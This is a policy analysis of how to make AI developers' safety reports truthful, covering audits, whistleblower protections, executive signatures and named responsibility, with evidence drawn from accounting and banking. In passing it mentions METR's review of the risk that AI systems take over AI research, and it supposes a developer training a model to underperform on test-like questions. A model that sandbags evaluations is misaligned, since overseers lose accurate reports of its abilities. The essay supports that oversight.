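The wording of the claims makes proof harder still. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". A court could hardly decide whether that was false, even with all the company's files. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies do not make standardised risk claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify, so talk of auditing them is premature. She is right about overall judgments of risk, but an auditor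 can check simpler claims, such as which model staff tested and how many times.

Reviewers learn more with better access. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic had no veto over what they published, but it could redact confidential information.

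METR used extensive internal data for its next review, which covered the risk that AI systems could take over AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. A signatory would have to certify claims about whether a model has crossed such a threshold. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore cannot see most of the grounds for METR's doubts, and a regulator would need the unredacted version to take the matter further.

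### What audits will add

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. According to the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor and the developer must have no financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer can stop the auditor from copying documents or taking notes. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted report, and the copy it sends to the Attorney General is also redacted.

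Suppose a safety report contains 200 figures and two are false. An auditor who compares 20 random figures with the logs has a 19% chance of picking a false one. She would have to check 59 for an even chance. But people usually falsify the figures that matter, so she would do better to check the 20 closest to a threshold.

A determined liar could still give the auditor false logs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and they consider the top two levels infeasible for now. An Illinois audit in 2028 may therefore catch careless mistakes and clumsy lies but miss a careful fraud.

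The developer also chooses the auditor and can replace a strict one the following year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a test of one remedy at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard. The rechecks were easier than they would be for AI, because a smokestack reading has a right answer. Illinois could still adopt random assignment, although it would need enough qualified auditors.

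Levi, Ridgway and colleagues suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers consider a trial audit before the audit duty begins. A company that ignored the results would find it harder to claim good faith later.

### Relying on insiders

Employees often know about fraud before any auditor does. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name became public, the employee said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their job change significantly.

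In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI gave no further details.

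The researchers accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

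Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these accounts who is right. A developer needs to protect secrets, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while doing safety work. But colleagues deciding whether to report a false figure can become more cautious without knowing who is right. Suppose eight people know about a hidden test run, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 34%. If the dismissals cut each person's chance to 2%, the chance of at least one report falls to 15%.

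The case also exposes a gap in the law. California protects certain safety staff when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107.1*, 2025). Illinois has nearly the same list but adds its emergency management agency. Neither list includes outside evaluators or auditors, even those the developer has hired. An engineer who tells METR about a missing test run may therefore have no protection, though she would clearly be protected if she told the Attorney General. Legislatures should add evaluators and auditors to these lists and give employees a secure way to reach them, so that an engineer does not have to guess which details she can share.

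### What the state laws protect

California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reasonably believes that the company has broken the law, including SB 53's ban on false statements, and reports it to the authorities. California also protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

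An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to the company's decision, the company has to prove that it would have made the same decision anyway. She can ask for a court order, which stays in force during an appeal, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code § 1107.1*. If she wins, the company may also have to pay her legal fees.

The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several weaknesses in the law. Contractors generally have no protection, although developers often hire them to test models. The maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000, one hundredth of the $1 million fine a company might avoid by silencing a witness. An employee can use the company's anonymous reporting channel if she acts in good faith, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief.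 If her suspicion was a weak guess and someone discovers her identity, she may have no claim.

The Illinois Act does not include retaliation among the violations that lead to fines, and it gives employees no right to sue. A dismissed engineer would have to seek a remedy under the state's separate Whistleblower Act. New York employees have only the state's general whistleblower law, but it is broader than California's in some respects. The Institute for Law and AI notes that it covers contractors, as well as dangers to public health that don't involve a violation of law. The harm can be to a single person, whereas California's extra protection for safety staff requires a catastrophic risk.

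None of the three AI laws pays people for reporting. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases worth more than $1 million, and Thakur received about $48.6 million under the False Claims Act for exposing Ranbaxy. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where such rewards are often available, but only 14% in industries where they are not. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

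For rewards to work, penalties would have to be much larger than SB 53's. Even 30% of a $1 million penalty is only $300,000, which might not cover six months' pay for a senior AI researcher who could struggle to find another job in the industry. Rewards could also tempt an employee to let a false report go out and claim the money later. A law could discourage this by reducing the reward for anyone who knew about the error before publication and did not tell the signatory.

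## Whether signing and naming make reports more accurate

No American law yet requires an AI developer's executive to sign a safety report, so nobody has measured whether a signature makes these reports more accurate. The closest evidence comes from laboratory games, company accounts, audits and British banks. Most of it suggests a small effect, and some of the more careful comparisons show none.

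### Signing at the top of a form

The best-known paper on the subject, since retracted, is *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient and decreases dishonest self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012). It claimed that people lie less if they sign a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom. The idea was that signing first makes people think about honesty before they can cheat.

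In two laboratory studies, 101 and 60 students did a paid task and then reported their scores and travel expenses on a mock tax form. In the third study, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their odometer readings. Customers who signed at the top of the form appeared to report driving about 2,400 more miles than those who signed at the bottom. Governments began trying out signatures at the top of their own forms.

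All five original authors later joined a project that failed to reproduce the result. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six studies with 5,794 participants, who could earn more by exaggerating their results on dice rolls, word scrambles or puzzles. The position of the signature made no detectable difference in any of the studies. The first of the original experiments had found that signing first cut exaggerated scores by about one standard deviation, a very large effect. One of the six studies repeated that experiment with 1,235 people and found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations.

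Kristal and colleagues also noticed that the insurance customers who signed at the top had driven about 15,000 fewer miles than the others before the experiment began. Random assignment would almost never produce such a gap among 13,000 people. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog that examines research data, concluded that someone had fabricated the mileage figures. The figures were spread almost evenly between 0 and 50,000 miles, whereas real mileage clusters around a typical distance. The journal retracted the paper that September, according to a co-author's note on Many Co-Authors (2023).

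This episode is about where to put a signature, so a legislature deciding whether to require one can learn little from it. Kristal and colleagues make the same point. Their dice study found no difference between signing at the bottom and not signing at all, but they did not think that was enough evidence to settle whether signing has an effect.

Other experiments have compared signing with not signing. In *Collective Honesty?*, 2 of the 20 people who signed exaggerated their scores, compared with 9 of the 23 who did not sign. If one more signer had exaggerated, the difference would not have been statistically significant. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* drew on seven larger studies and concluded that written promises to be honest may help, but only a little.

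The largest test is Janis Zickfeld and colleagues' *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content* (2025). More than 21,000 people played a game in which they could evade tax, and most of them first agreed to one of 21 oaths. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven had no significant effect. The wording of an oath therefore seems to matter more than where on the page people sign it.

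The participants in these experiments reported their own behaviour, usually minutes after the event. An AI developer's head of safety signs for other people's work, and she is more likely to fail to ask about a missing test run than to invent a score. None of the experiments measured whether signing makes someone check a colleague's figures.

### When executives first swore to their accounts

On 27 June 2002, a month before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of several hundred large companies to certify their accounts under oath by 14 August. If investors thought an oath made accounts more reliable, share prices should have risen at companies that certified and fallen at those that missed the deadline.

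Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found neither effect among 688 companies in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*. "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad," Haslem told Florida State University (2007). But *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) studied the same order and found that certifying companies' shares rose on average by more than the market's movements would explain. Among 42 bank holding companies, the gain on the day of certification was between 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points and came mostly from banks that certified before the deadline.

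*Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies whose executives voluntarily certified their accounts were less likely to inflate their profits. This may be because honest companies were more willing to certify, rather than because certifying made them honest. The same explanation could apply if a few AI developers volunteered to sign their safety reports and those reports were more accurate than average.

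Share prices are also an indirect measure, because they reflect what investors believed about the accounts, not whether the accounts were right. Investors in 2002 had much other information about these companies, including years of audited results. Readers of a safety report usually have much less to compare it with, so they could learn more from a credible signature. It could also mislead them more if the signatory had checked nothing.

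### Did manipulation fall after Sarbanes-Oxley?

Researchers studying the accuracy of financial reports often look at accruals, the parts of a company's profit that depend on estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. A manager can raise this year's profit by making the estimates more optimistic. Unusually large accruals are therefore a sign of manipulation, though an unreliable one, because a company may have legitimate reasons for them.

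*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys, 2008) found that this kind of manipulation grew from 1987 until the Act passed in 2002 and then fell significantly. Managers then relied more on changing the business itself to reach a profit target, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The resulting accounts can be accurate, so an executive can certify them honestly.

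Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed finance chiefs for *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* and concluded that companies routinely destroy value in legal ways to hit earnings targets. They estimated that the losses exceed those from the famous frauds.

An AI developer could respond to a signature rule in the same way. Suppose its model scores 24% on the biology test, just below the 25% threshold, and the engineers think a better prompt would add five points. If they don't try it, the head of safety can truthfully certify 24%. The developer could also train the model to do badly on questions that resemble the test. A signature rule would encourage both if it held signers strictly to the reported numbers but didn't set a standard for how hard the developer must try to get the model's best score.

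The fall in accrual manipulation is also hard to credit to certification. The same Act created a regulator for auditors, stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audited, protected whistleblowers and later required audits of companies' internal controls. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2002, which must have frightened other auditors. Manipulation was also unusually high just before the Act, so it might have fallen anyway. Nearly all large listed companies came under the new rules at about the same time, so researchers had few similar companies outside the rules to compare them with.

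### The chief executive whom a jury acquitted

Prosecutions might show that false certificates have consequences, but there have been few. Ten years after the Act, Michael Rapoport reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Law's Big Weapon Sits Idle* (2012) that prosecutors had rarely brought charges under section 906, the criminal certification provision. One reason is that prosecutors who can prove the required knowledge can usually charge fraud anyway.

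Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. The company had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, and all five of the company's former finance chiefs testified against Scrushy. His lawyers argued that the witnesses were blaming him to get lighter sentences. The jury acquitted him of all 36 charges, including false certification.

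In 2009, a state judge ruled in a shareholder lawsuit, under the lower civil standard of proof, that Scrushy had known about the fraud, and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion. His certificate had not made it much easier for prosecutors to prove beyond reasonable doubt what he knew. An AI executive's certificate would have the same weakness unless it recorded the questions she had asked.

The certificate may have had more effect on Weston Smith, the finance chief. He certified false accounts in August 2002 and went to prosecutors in March 2003, shortly before the next annual certificate was due. If the prospect of signing again helped him decide, certification exposed the fraud by making a subordinate unwilling to continue. Nobody can count how often this happens, because an executive who refuses to sign may get the figures corrected without anyone outside noticing. The possibility that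 a subordinate will refuse is one of the better arguments for requiring signatures from people below the chief executive.

### Naming the auditor

The closest test of naming alone comes from audits. A firm such as Deloitte or KPMG audits a company's accounts, and one of the firm's partners leads the work. For a long time, British and American audit reports carried only the firm's name. Both countries then required firms to name the partner, but left most of the partner's other duties unchanged.

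In Britain, audit partners have had to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared the first year of signatures with the year before. Unusual accruals fell, fewer companies narrowly met an earnings target, and auditors more often issued qualified opinions, which express reservations about the accounts, but audit fees also rose.

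Accounts in 2009 could have changed because of the financial crisis, so Carcello and Li also compared British companies with companies in the United States and other European countries. If unusual accruals fell from 8% to 6% of assets in Britain and from 8% to 7% elsewhere, this method, called difference-in-differences, would attribute only one percentage point of the British fall to the signature rule. The results still generally favoured the rule. In one such comparison, unusual accruals fell in Britain by an extra 4.1% of assets, a large difference.

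Later work makes the British result look less secure. Min Liu (2020), in *Real and accrual-based earnings management*, studied British companies suspected of manipulating their earnings because they had only just reached a target. She found no significant change in either real or accrual-based manipulation after the signature rule. She could reproduce the fall in unusual accruals that Carcello and Li had reported only if she ignored the other ways companies might be manipulating profits. But Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information*, found that analysts had better information about British companies after the rule.

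The Netherlands also introduced a rule requiring partner signatures. In *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) compared Dutch audits before and after the rule, and also compared them with British audits. They found no substantial change in quality, and calculated that their tests would probably have detected an effect large enough to matter.

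The American rule is weaker. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of listed companies, first considered making partners sign reports in their own names. Audit firms objected that this would expose partners to lawsuits without improving audits. Since 31 January 2017, firms have had to name the partner on a separate form, which can appear on the regulator's website up to 35 days after the report is first filed. The partner still signs the report with the firm's name.

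Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What’s in a Name?*, show how much the choice of comparison matters. They first compared thousands of companies with themselves a year earlier. After the rule, unusual accruals and the estimated risk of misstatement were lower, although auditors seemed to make more mistakes in their opinions on internal controls. They then asked whether the same changes had happened where the rule made no difference, using three comparison groups:

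- large companies that had already named their audit partner at the annual shareholders' meeting and posted a recording or transcript online;
- companies whose audit reports came out in the seven months before the rule started;
- British companies, whose auditors had been signing since 2009.

Most of the improvement disappeared. Companies whose auditors were newly named did not do significantly better, in the statistical sense, than the first two groups on eight of nine measures of audit quality. On the ninth, they recognised bad news in their accounts sooner. The comparison with British companies, which covered fewer measures, also showed no significant effect. Audit fees at companies with newly named auditors rose about 4% more than at companies that had already named their partners, but no more than at companies that reported just before the rule.

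The study could have been too small to detect a real effect. The plausible effects on unusual accruals ranged from a fall of 1.9% of assets to a rise of 1.4%, at least in the comparison with companies that had already named their partners, and the largest plausible fall is less than half the British estimate. Chan Li worked on both papers, and they measured accruals in similar ways, so method probably does not explain the difference between their results.

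Other researchers disagree about the American rule. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found better audits, higher fees and faster reports in its first year. But they relied on a simple before-and-after comparison. Cunningham and colleagues also found improvements with that kind of comparison, but these largely vanished when they added other companies. *Does the Disclosure of an Audit Engagement Partner’s Name Improve the Audit* (2021), which followed companies for up to three years, also reports an improvement overall, but found no significant effect when it compared American companies with British ones.

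Blay and colleagues found no improvement when Dutch partners signed their reports. Steven Harris, a member of the PCAOB's board, had thought a signature on the report itself would affect people more than a name on a website, and he called the separate form a compromise. A more likely explanation for the American results seems to be that partners already had strong reasons to be careful, because clients can sue them and the regulator can punish them personally. An AI developer's head of safety faces much less outside pressure, so naming her could have a larger effect than naming an American auditor did. That is a reasonable hope, but no study has tested it.

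### What names do to caution and reputation

Naming auditors may have led them to raise more false alarms. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (Abbott, Boland and colleagues, 2022) found that auditors issued more "going concern" warnings after the American rule, but that more of them were false alarms. An auditor gives this warning when it doubts that a company will survive the next year. A false alarm can damage a company, because banks may refuse to lend to a company whose auditor expects it to fail.

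Named signatories at AI developers would probably hedge more too, and if every report were hedged, officials could not tell which models needed attention. More caution would be welcome if developers currently understate the danger, but it does not make a report more accurate. Researchers can count how many companies survived after a warning, but for most AI risks, nobody can tell afterwards whether a warning was wrong or whether it prevented the harm.

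Names become more useful as the people named build up a record. *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) describes research by Daniel Aobdia, Vincent Castellani and Paul Richardson on what happens when a company has to correct accounts a named partner had approved. The shares of that partner's other clients performed 0.86 percentage points worse than those of other companies affected by the news, apparently because investors had looked up who else the partner audited. The researchers argue that studies of a rule's first year will miss this benefit, a fair criticism of much of the evidence on naming.

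Readers would have less evidence for judging the signer of an AI safety report than for judging an audit partner. An audit partner may have several listed clients, and companies regularly publish corrections to their accounts. A head of safety might sign five reports a year for one developer, and an error in them may never become public. If it did, readers could already blame the developer without knowing who signed the report. Naming the signer would be most useful if she later moved to another company.

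Naming one person may also make colleagues less careful. *What's in a Name? Reputation and Monitoring in the Audit Market* presents a theoretical model in which a second partner checks the named partner's work. Once the public can blame the named partner alone, the second partner has less to lose from a bad audit and less reason to check it. Similarly, an AI developer's chief executive might stop asking about the biology tests because someone else's name is on them.

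*The Value of Ex Ante Auditor Disclosure* points out that nearly all this research concerns names that the public learns after the work is finished. An AI law could require a developer to name the signatory before testing begins. The signatory would then have time to influence the tests, and the developer could not respond to a bad result by finding someone more willing to sign.

### Named managers in British banks

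After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in March 2016, each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of her responsibilities, and a regulator must approve her appointment. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, regulators can punish her if she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Managers do not certify the accuracy of a particular report, so the regime is more a test of named responsibility than of signatures.

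The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, reviewed the regime after four years. In its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry.

These figures are very weak evidence of better behaviour. The PRA was asking people it supervises whether its own policy worked, and it urges caution for that reason. According to Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, the survey covered fewer than 10% of the 1,500 firms under the regime. Everyone Reid interviewed for that article asked to remain anonymous, so people in the industry may not feel free to criticise the regime openly.

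An independent survey of bank staff is more informative, because employees have less reason than their bosses to flatter the regulator. The share who agreed that senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. But more banks joined the survey between those years, and there was no comparison group, so the rise might have had other causes.

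The PRA's records show less change than its survey does. In about four and a half years, banks and insurers reported disciplining senior managers for misconduct 16 times, which the PRA considered modest given about 7,850 senior manager posts. The PRA found nearly 400 events between 2014 and 2018 that led firms to cut someone's bonus, but could not show that the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent. It had opened investigations into 26 individuals since January 2016, and most of the cases finished by 2020 involved older rules.

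Two of the few penalties involved problems similar to false safety reports. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for not making sure that the bank got enough assurance that its main supplier was ready for a move to a new computer system. TSB moved its customers to the system in 2018, and many could not use their accounts for weeks. A head of safety who accepts a testing team's form reporting no problems, without asking what evidence supports it, would be making a similar mistake.

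The other case was about a false statement to a regulator. In 2019 Barclays wrote to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) that its chief executive, Jes Staley, had not been close to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley had approved the letter. The FCA later obtained emails in which he called Epstein one of his most cherished friends. It decided Staley had acted recklessly and banned him from senior jobs in finance. A tribunal upheld the ban in June 2025 and set his fine at about £1.1 million.

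Staley's case shows that a regulator can hold a named manager liable for a misleading company statement without proving a deliberate lie to a jury. But Staley knew the facts first-hand, and a chief executive who approves a wrong biology score usually does not, so the FCA's success is weak evidence of how a case against that executive would go.

HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) proposed changes to reduce the regime's burden on firms without lowering standards. These include requiring a regulator's advance approval for fewer appointments and removing from legislation the rules under which firms certify less senior staff each year. At the same time, the regulators consulted on changes they could make without Parliament, such as more flexibility over temporary replacements, and planned to finalise these in 2026.

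Banks had complained mostly about paperwork and slow approvals. UK Finance's *SMCR*, an earlier survey by the industry's trade association, found that managers clearly understood how they could be held accountable, but that some people thought the regime encouraged them to record decisions instead of improving the firm's culture. The proposals keep the central requirement that a named person be responsible for each part of the business. An AI law could do the same with two or three people at each developer, without requiring annual certificates for hundreds of staff.

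### How to test a signature rule on AI reports

A legislature could find out whether signatures work only if it starts collecting data before it introduces them. The number of corrections that developers publish is the obvious measure, but it can rise when reports become more reliable. Suppose a developer makes ten errors a year and corrects two of them, and after a signature rule takes effect it still makes ten but corrects six. Its reports are now more reliable, but they look worse because the number of corrections has tripled.

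Something similar seems to have happened with company accounts. GAO found that the share of listed American companies announcing a correction rose from 3.7% in 2002 to 6.8% by September 2005. Companies and auditors were probably looking harder for errors after Sarbanes-Oxley, and few people think the accounts themselves became nearly twice as bad.

A better measure would be the share of figures that an independent team finds to be wrong when it checks a random sample against the developer's test logs. The team should not know which reports are signed. It should also record how long the developer took to correct known errors, how many tests the developer ran, and how often the developer replaced a number with a vague phrase, because a rule could reduce errors by making reports less informative.

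There are few frontier developers, but each report contains many figures. Suppose developers publish 40 reports a year and the team checks 50 figures in each, for a total of 2,000. If the error rate fell from 4% to 2%, a sample of about 1,150 figures from before the rule and 1,150 from after it would normally be enough to detect the change. But errors come in clusters, because one faulty marking script can cause errors throughout a chapter. With moderate clustering, 2,000 figures might provide only as much information as 580 unrelated ones. Researchers would then need about two years of reports from before the rule and two years from after it, and developers will have changed their models and tests several times by then.

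If a signature rule started alongside the new state bans on false statements or the Illinois audits, nobody could separate its effect from theirs, just as with Sarbanes-Oxley. Comparing states would not help, since a developer normally publishes the same report for the whole country.

A regulator could get around this by varying the rule within each report. Before testing begins, it could randomly choose half of the subjects covered, which might include biology and hacking, and require a named person to sign the chapters on them. Both halves would come from the same company in the same month and face the same audits. Some of the benefit would spread to the unsigned half, for example if the company improved its logs for every test, so the comparison would tend to understate the effect of signing. The ordinary ban on false statements would still apply to the unsigned chapters.

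Researchers could test whether signing makes reports more accurate before any law requires it. They could train a model to be modestly good at a harmless skill that stands in for a dangerous one, then hire teams of engineers to test the model and write reports. Each team would get a bonus for finishing early with a low score, but one of its runs would produce a high score. In half the teams, a named leader would have to sign a statement that the report included every run, and would lose her pay if it did not.

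Because the researchers would know the model's true ability and have every log, they could measure accuracy directly. They could also see whether signatories asked more questions or just wrote more cautiously. With 30 teams in each group, the experiment would probably detect a fall in omitted runs from 50% to 15%, but would miss a fall to 40%.
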